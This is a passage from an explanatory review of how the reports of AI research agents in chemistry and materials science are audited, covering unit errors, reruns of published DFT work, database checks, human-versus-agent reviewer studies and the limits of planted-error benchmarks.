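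At most 2.3% of the rows in any analysis had this error, and removing them hardly changed overall prediction accuracy. But the errors were concentrated in certain materials, including ordinary (bulk) iron–silicon samples, where they affected 451 of 2,211 rows (20%). These near-zero values lowered the bulk average by about a fifth, so nanostructured samples appeared 69% better than bulk ones. Without the bad rows, the advantage fell to 36%, roughly as expected, since 1.69 × 0.80 is about 1.35.

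In a separate series, a unit error made a material look better than it was. The agents stored a value of 2.97 as zT, when the real figure was probably about 0.84. A validation agent recommended keeping such rows because they were below the limit of 3.5. A range test can't distinguish a wrong unit from an unusual material. The database listed the unit beside each value, so checking the units would have caught both mistakes.

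### What running a calculation again brings up

Published papers written by humans also contain these kinds of errors. In *Towards grounded autonomous research*, Huang (2026) told an agent to reproduce the results of 111 published DFT papers. The agent came within 5% of the published value for 76% of 571 numerical claims. Without being asked for criticism, it also raised 88 substantive concerns about roughly 42% of the papers.

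| When the concern arose | Concerns |
|---|---|
| While reading the paper | 2 |
| After a calculation failed | 22 |
| After comparing a successful calculation with the paper | 50 |
| After a second, independent calculation | 14 |

One of the two concerns found by reading was about a corrupted file. The other was about a physically impossible energy of 142 Ry (about 1,900 eV) for a molecule sticking to a surface.

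In a less obvious case, the paper gave the splitting between two of tungsten disulfide's electron levels as 571 meV, but the agent calculated 429. The agent came within 2% of the paper's result for a similar material, molybdenum disulfide, so its setup was probably sound. Huang later compared the tungsten result with experiments, which give 400 to 410 meV. The published 571 may well have matched the original output file.

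Huang's conclusion from the 86 later concerns, that scientific scrutiny depends on running calculations, is too strong because the agent had no instruction to write down doubts as it read. In a follow-up on a single paper, Huang asked the agent to list its concerns before any calculation, and it listed 14.

The calculations were still necessary to find out which concerns mattered. The paper was about very small transistors, and the agent expected a more accurate functional to give a larger band gap (the energy range that electrons in the material can't have) and therefore sharper switching. The gap grew by 69%, but the switching became slightly less sharp.

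A single rerun won't find everything. Two separate runs on the same 12 papers raised overlapping kinds of concern for only seven of them.

### Correct numbers under too broad a claim

The agents in the thermoelectric project recorded 1,474 findings and relations over 100 analyses. Hashimoto and Tomai drew 30 of these statements at random and had Claude compare them with the saved records. Twelve were consistent, 15 were partly consistent, two were inconsistent and one had no number to check. Most of the 15 had correct numbers but added a generalisation that the records didn't support, such as "stable across all cycles", so a check of the numbers alone would have passed them.

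The sample is small, so the share of fully consistent statements could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. The researchers read Claude's judgements but didn't themselves compare the statements with the records. Two models later regraded the statements without seeing the first verdicts, but the researchers hadn't yet ruled on the results.

A reviewer can check a number against the record it came from, but checking a claim such as "stable across all cycles" requires the records from every cycle. Ordinary code could flag words such as "all", "always" and "stable" and make the agent list the runs that support each claim. The list wouldn't prove the claim, but it would show a reviewer which runs were missing.

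A conclusion can also fail in practice, even if every simulated number is right, because it depends on an assumption that the reader may not notice. The paper on transistors concluded that devices with a 5-nanometre gate could meet the industry's performance targets, but its simulations assumed that the electrical contacts had no resistance. Huang's agent calculated that the 5 nm device would miss the targets if the contact resistance exceeded 31 Ω·µm. The best contacts to such materials have a resistance of about 50 to 800 Ω·µm.

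The agent also overreached when its first audit called the paper's conclusion "FALSIFIED". A fresh session replaced this with a graded verdict that the conclusion was robust at 7 nm, marginal at 6 nm and failing at 5 nm. Even "robust" seems generous, because the limit at 7 nm was 125 Ω·µm, near the low end of the range for real contacts.

### Testing a method on a known answer

An agent should try its method on a problem with a known answer before using it on a new one. If it plans to predict the pKa of a new acid, it can run the same procedure on acetic acid first. A result of 13 would be enough to reject the procedure.

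The test needs to resemble the real problem. Molybdenum disulfide was a good control for tungsten disulfide because the two have similar structures. Success on small organic molecules would be weak evidence for a transition-metal compound, where Lee and Rondinelli's agent had much more trouble without the published details.

A faulty method can also pass a test because its errors cancel, as they probably did in some of the unguarded DREAMS runs. The transistor software in Huang's study had several bugs, including one type that counted electrons twice, and some of the bugs canceled each other on the published designs. Separating them required tests with other device shapes and finer or coarser grids. Several varied test cases are therefore better than one well-known example.

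Another drawback of famous examples is that the model may reproduce the answer from its training data. Lee and Rondinelli told their agent to ignore any prior knowledge from QUESTDB, but an instruction can't guarantee that it will. A team could use unpublished measurements instead.

### Comparing with a second method

When nobody knows the right answer, a second method is useful for checking a result, unless it has the same flaw as the first. The two fast potentials in MatHarness may have shared a flaw in this way.

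Comparing results with the literature is useful only if somebody acts on a disagreement. In a study of platinum compounds, the agent Quntur found a different trend from the published one. It attributed this to differences in method, although Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues point out that different methods should still give the same trend. They think most of Quntur's results for the key structures were wrong. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a disagreement blocks the conclusion, so that the agent can't explain it away afterwards.

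As with the chemist's docking molecules, an experimental measurement used to choose a method can't also test it. For acetylacetone in water, CPCM predicted the wrong balance between the molecule's two forms. After users asked for a comparison with earlier studies, Quntur switched to SMD and came within 1 kcal/mol of the measured value. This agreement is a sensible reason to prefer SMD for similar molecules, but it isn't an independent test of SMD.

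### Looking the answer up in an outside database

Software can check some claims against databases without another calculation. Polat and colleagues ran deterministic checks on four language models, covering formulas, formation energies and other facts. When the code flagged an error, it sent the model the reference value and a prompt to correct the error.

Correction was the easy part. The models fixed 80% to 97% of the errors that the code flagged, but the share it detected ranged from 19% to 94%, depending on the type of claim and the method of detection. If false alarms do no harm, the share of wrong answers that remains is:

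Remaining errors = initial errors × (1 − share detected × share repaired)

For molecular formulas, the code detected 82% of the errors and the models repaired 97% of those. At these rates, the error rate should fall from 22% to 4.5%, and it fell to 4%. For formation energies, the initial error rate was 31%, and the code detected only 19% of the errors. Even perfect repair would leave about 25% of the answers wrong, and the measured rate was 24%. If the code detected 82% of these errors and the models repaired 90% of those, about 8% of the answers would still be wrong.

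The code often missed errors because it couldn't recognise the claims that contained them. For example, one model wrote its formulas with special subscript characters that the code couldn't read. Half of that model's formulas were wrong, and the code caught almost none of them.

Polat and colleagues added a test that flagged an answer when repeated attempts disagreed. This raised error detection for formation energies to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. The test also flagged many correct answers, and it didn't give the model a reference value, so the model often replaced one wrong number with another.

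The reference values may be unsuitable. The code flagged 116 band gaps as wrong, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database values had been calculated with the PBE functional, which typically underestimates band gaps by 1 to 2 eV, so "correcting" those 107 answers would have made them less accurate. When the researchers accepted either the experimental or the calculated value, the error rate for band gaps fell from 34.6% to zero. A database check therefore needs to record how each reference value was obtained and under what conditions.

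Many results from a new study won't be in any database. The chemist could look up compound C's formula if somebody has registered it, but probably not the energy needed to bend C into this enzyme's pocket. To check the 3.1 kcal/mol figure, she could have the agent calculate the same kind of energy for a flexible molecule whose value is well established, then repeat the calculation on C with a different type of functional.

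## Human reviewers and automated audits compared

The chemist could also review the report on compound C herself. That takes far longer than running an audit agent, so she needs to know which errors a person would catch but the agent would miss, and which the agent would catch but a person would miss. The best evidence would be a study that gave the same chemistry run to a layered audit (ordinary code first, then judge models) and, separately, to human reviewers, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest studies are an experiment with planted errors in a machine-learning paper and two smaller comparisons in chemistry.

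### Searching a paper for planted errors

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every request its agents make. An audit agent can search these checkpoints, the code and the data, and answer a scientist's questions about them.

To test whether this helps people find mistakes, the team had agents write a paper about a run on predicting the effects of protein mutations. A language model then proposed 75 errors that would make the paper contradict the code or the agents' logs. The team removed duplicates and errors that were too easy or too hard to find in the time allowed, which left 36.

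The team randomly assigned eight machine-learning researchers to two groups of four and gave each researcher an hour to review the paper. Both groups had the paper and its code. One group also had the checkpoints and the audit agent, while the other could search the code for keywords but couldn't use any AI.

| | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
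| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Different planted errors found, per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Queen and colleagues describe this as finding 14 times as many errors. That ratio is fragile because the group without the agent found only one planted error in total, and finding a second would have halved the ratio. The gap is still large, but the agent may not explain all of it. Some planted errors may have contradicted only the logs, which the group without the agent didn't have. The ban on AI was also artificial, since many researchers would now use a coding agent to read an unfamiliar repository.

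Even with the audit agent, the four people missed most of the 36 errors, each finding 3.5 on average, or about 10%. If no two of them found the same error, together they found 14 and missed 22. The team didn't test the agent alone on this paper, so it's unclear what the people added.

The experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate either. Nineteen findings from the group with the agent and 20 from the other group matched no planted error, but some of these may have been real errors, since a paper written by agents probably had unplanted ones too. At least one was a false alarm. The audit agent reported a numerical inconsistency, then withdrew the objection after a participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper and the agent recognised that the two numbers measured different things. The agent was right to withdraw this objection, but it may also withdraw a valid one in response to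 a bad argument.

Queen and colleagues also tested audit agents without people. They took 50 claims from a study of variable stars, corrupted 25 and asked an agent to find them. They scored it with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are right) and recall R (the share of errors found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 when it had the checkpoints and 0.268 when it had only the report. So it was very good at comparing a claim with a record but poor at recognising a false claim from the text alone.

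The layout of the records also affected how much the auditors caught. They missed more in reports from two other research systems. In one report, the figure for data coverage had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary file pointed to a different file for the true value. In another, the team had deleted a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was spread over several experiments.

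### Two comparisons in chemistry

Chemists often plan a synthesis backwards, starting with the molecule they want and ending with ones they can buy. In *ReTRACE*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that plans routes this way and an automatic audit that checks them. Ordinary code first tests the structures, then a judge model checks each reaction for reasons the route would fail.

A researcher with a background in synthetic chemistry reviewed 59 of the routes, which contained 274 reaction steps. The researcher's verdicts matched the audit's on 57 routes (96.6%) and 267 steps (97.4%). The audit had passed one of the other two routes and failed the other. Agreement on routes was still 0.93 out of 1 after correcting for chance agreement, which would be high if nearly every route passed.

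However, the 59 routes led to only six target molecules. Xie and colleagues also call the review "targeted and non-blind", so the chemist could presumably see the audit's verdict.

Agreement was lower in a study of catalysis records. For *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract experiments from 561 papers on breaking down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles, into records with fields such as catalyst, temperature and yield. A different model then judged each record against the paper. People checked 112 of the records by hand, and their judgments matched the model's on 96 of them (85.7%).

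This sample was deliberately harder than average. The researchers also had a simpler program that graded records by matching them to a hand-made reference set. People checked every record on which this program and the judge disagreed, but only some of those on which they agreed. For example, the judge might agree with people on 75% of disputed records and 95% of undisputed ones. If half the sample is disputed, the judge agrees with people on 85% of the sample. If only a fifth of all records are disputed, its agreement across all records is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 95%, or 91%.

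Seeing the verdict may have raised the chemist's agreement with it, and the choice of difficult records probably lowered the judge's. We therefore can't conclude from the 96.6% and the 85.7% that the route audit was better.

### When the reviewer has seen the verdict

Knowing the audit's verdict can change how a reviewer checks a route. If the audit failed the route, checking the stated reason is quicker than searching for problems, so she may stop once that reason seems plausible. If the audit passed it, she has nothing in particular to look at and may skim. She may also go along with the verdict on a borderline case, where she could defend either answer.

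This can make an audit look much better than it is. If a is the share of cases on which she would have agreed with the audit anyway, and d is the share of her disagreements on which she gives way, then:

Measured agreement = a + (1 − a) × d

Suppose a reviewer would agree with only 80% of routes in a blind review, but defers on five out of six of the rest in a non-blind one. The measured agreement would then be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.83, or about 97%, close to what Xie and colleagues found. Nothing suggests that their chemist did this, but a non-blind review can't rule it out.

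Language models can have the same problem, like the auditor that followed PaperAnchor's faulty recipes.

A chemist who wants to find as many errors as possible should look at the audit's flags, which seem to have helped the participants in the DiscoveryAgent experiment. If she wants to know how reliable the audit is, she should record her own verdicts on a sample before seeing the audit's, then compare the two. If she sees the audit's verdicts first, she is likely to miss the same errors it missed, and the comparison won't reveal them.

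### What each side catches

The audit in ReTRACE was good at finding contradictions in a drawing. With one of the models Xie and colleagues tested, it failed 497 of 1,250 routes. In 23% of the failed routes, carbon atoms appeared or vanished without a reagent to supply or remove them. In another 35%, the drawn product had atoms joined in the wrong places or a ring of the wrong size. One product had 18 carbons instead of 19. A program that counts atoms would catch that error, which a person could easily miss after looking at a few hundred drawings.

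Chemists found different problems when they prepared to make two of the proposed compounds in the laboratory. One route included a step that attaches a phosphate group, but an exposed acid group elsewhere on the molecule could have reacted instead. The route also left a coupling reaction until late, when the molecule's bulk would lower the yield and a phosphate bond might break. In ReTRACE's workflow, the audit checks routes before the chemists see them, so this one had presumably passed. Nothing in the drawing was contradictory, and their objections were about how the reactions would go in practice. The chemists protected the acid group, moved the coupling to the start and made the compound.

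People can also use information that the software leaves out. The pipeline for the catalysis records removed all graphs because software reads them unreliably, but a person with the paper can read a yield off a plot. The judge was better than the matching program at noticing when a record mixed values from two related experiments, which was the source of many of the errors. Checking for these mix-ups is tedious for a person, since a paper may describe a dozen runs that differ only in temperature or time.

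The split between routine errors for software and scientific errors for people isn't clean. In a DiscoveryAgent study of immune cells, the research agent needed to identify paralogs, genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with "CD" counted as one family. The names don't indicate ancestry, and an audit after the run revealed the mistake, which undermined that round's conclusion. The biologist in charge compared the system to an early-stage graduate student, who does well-defined analyses competently but needs direction and occasional correction.

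The hand recalculation in the PaperAnchor test found errors that both models had passed, so a team should not assume that two models will catch everything.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Models have become much better at finding planted errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) studied this in economics, where their project had used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating government policies. They classified research errors in a system called CRED and measured how many of these errors various models detected. The first reasoning models found about 30%. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

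The 99% figure applies to papers with one planted error each. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper had several, as bad papers usually do. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to use in deciding which papers a human could skip.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on a different model from the one that scored 99%. They had an expert judge the flags from Codex 5.5 high, which was the best at finding errors when they chose it. The 99% therefore has no matching figure for false alarms. This is a serious gap, because a model that raises 20 objections to a paper has perfect recall if one of them is the planted error, even if the other 19 are wrong.

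Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Somebody who plants an error usually changes one passage and leaves the evidence against it in place. If they change C's score to −8.75 in the report, the docking file still has −8.57. But if the agent searched the wrong pocket from the start, the input, output, table and conclusion all agree, so an auditor looking for contradictions won't find any.

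Planted errors are also limited to those the planter can think of. A language model that invents mistakes will probably favour kinds that other language models recognise, and a benchmark built on a classification of errors can't include kinds missing from that classification. Planted errors can still be harder to catch than some real ones, because agents make plenty of crude mistakes and a careful planter can avoid those. The DiscoveryAgent team did this by removing its easiest errors.

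Tests on natural errors give lower figures, though none is recent enough to compare directly with the 99%. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. Some of the other flags may have marked real errors that nobody had noticed. The model dates from 2025, when scores on CRED were also low, so newer models would presumably do much better.

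*To Err Is Human* (2025) reported better precision for a GPT-5-based checker used on published AI papers. Human experts reviewed 316 flagged mistakes and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). This figure does not account for mistakes the checker missed. The checker looked only for errors with a definite right answer, such as incorrect calculations and formulas.

### A list of 872 errors in astrophysics

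In November 2026, a widely shared online project reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argues that many of them were the AI's own errors. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked one of them, Paul Torrey of the University of Virginia, to look at several claims about papers Torrey knew.

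The first entry on the list concerned a paper's claim that simulated galaxies matched real ones in how their content of heavier elements changed over time. The AI objected that the match relied on mixing different calibrations of the observations. Torrey thought that "match" was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported it, so it wasn't an error. The AI's proposed correction also relied heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because individual calibrations are uncertain.

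The project was also smaller than it sounded. It had screened about 50,000 papers, but only for problems such as retractions, copied text and leftover chatbot phrases, and had found little. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that the AI checked in depth, starting with 200 of the most cited. That is an average of 1.3 major errors per paper, high enough that someone should have questioned the list before publishing it.

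Durrett's account doesn't show how many of the 872 are wrong, because Torrey checked only a few and chose papers he knew. But he rejected the first entry, so the list can't have had much expert review. Durrett points out that people ended up spending time correcting the AI's errors in a project meant to correct human ones.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes a much better experience using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he knew. It flagged mistakes in five, and he checked each one himself and confirmed all five. One was in a paper he had co-written, in a calculation he had long had doubts about.

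Five flags are very few, but the contrast makes sense. A mathematical proof either works or it doesn't, but whether a simulation "matches" observations depends on what astronomers consider close enough. Another difference is that Castillo-Ramirez checked every flag before making it public, while the astronomers saw theirs afterwards. For an agent's chemistry report, flags about arithmetic or units probably deserve more trust than flags about whether a method was good enough.

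### Dividing the work

Software should do the checks that have a definite answer and recur in every run. *NeuDiff Agent* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that works out a crystal's structure from neutron-scattering data, is a good model. At each stage, ordinary code checks that values are physically possible, that the inputs fit together, that the calculation converged, and that the final file passes the field's standard validation program. If a check fails, the work stops until a person authorises a correction, and the software records the decision.

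The agent also asks for approval before any action that could change the results. On one data set, the whole job took 435 minutes by hand and an average of 86 to 94 minutes with the agent, depending on the model. The agent evidently saved time despite the approvals, though this was a single well-understood example. In a campaign with thousands of calculations, a chemist would tire of approval requests as quickly as of false alarms.

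*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) asks for human decisions less often. It distinguishes between the claim (what the author wrote), the artefact (what the computer ran) and the verdict (what the program returned). A good program makes the verdict reliable for the artefact, but it can't check whether the artefact tested the claim. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve this, because two models that misread a sentence in the same way will agree.

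Their procedure fixes the wording of the claims before any tool runs. An auditor then sees only the claims, the source and the final artefacts, so that the first agent's reasoning can't sway it. It writes out in plain words what each script does and compares that with the claim. It also changes one input at a time and reruns the check. For example, if moving the pocket leaves C's docking score unchanged, the program probably wasn't using the pocket position. The auditor then gives each claim one of five verdicts:

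- **Faithful:** it found no difference between the claim and what the computer tested.
- **Proof changed:** the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's.
- **Statement changed:** the computer tested something else.
- **Undecided:** the auditor can't establish whether the two match.
- **Not proven:** the test was the right one, but it didn't succeed.

People decide at four points. The examples in the table apply them to the docking job.

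| When | What the person decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The claims, what would count as success, and any reading that matters | Whether "bending C" means bending it in water |
| After the tools have run | Whether the software read each ambiguous claim correctly | Which relaxed shape the 3.1 kcal/mol starts from |
| After the audit | What to do about each mismatch | Rerun the calculation or change the sentence |
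| When the record is complete | Borderline cases of whether the person or the AI made a decision | Who chose the functional |

The second example is ambiguous. The DFT program relaxed C from its docked shape, so it probably stopped at the nearest stable shape. C may have another shape with a lower energy, and bending it from there to its docked shape would take more than 3.1 kcal/mol. Using either shape as the starting point is defensible, but the two results measure different things. Eigner and colleagues would have the software calculate both and let the chemist choose.

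The procedure has been demonstrated on only two mathematical claims, so there are no figures yet for how many errors it catches. If the software can't reach a tool, the run stops and reports why, a rule that is easy to adopt even without those figures. A pipeline that continues after its check breaks down, as DREAMS does, should at least mark the result as unchecked.

Sampling by hand comes between the automatic checks and the expert's decisions, and it is the only way to learn which errors the checks miss. The chemist should look at every result on which two checks disagree and at a random sample of those that passed every check. The sample has to include results the model was confident about, because the confidence scores were so unreliable on CRED.

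If she checks n randomly chosen results and finds no errors, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a random sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the pipeline's error rate is about 10% for 30 results, 5% for 60 and 1% for 300. Checking 30 results is enough to detect a very high error rate, but a claim that fewer than 1% of the numbers are wrong needs far more checking than most teams will do for one report. Teams can pool samples from several reports as long as the models, prompts and software stay the same.

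However well the audit performs, an expert should still decide whether a functional suits the molecule, whether a disagreement with experiment is large enough to matter, and whether a word like "matches" is fair. For compound C, the chemist also has to decide whether its 0.19 kcal/mol lead over B in docking, a rough method, is a reason to make C first or to test both.
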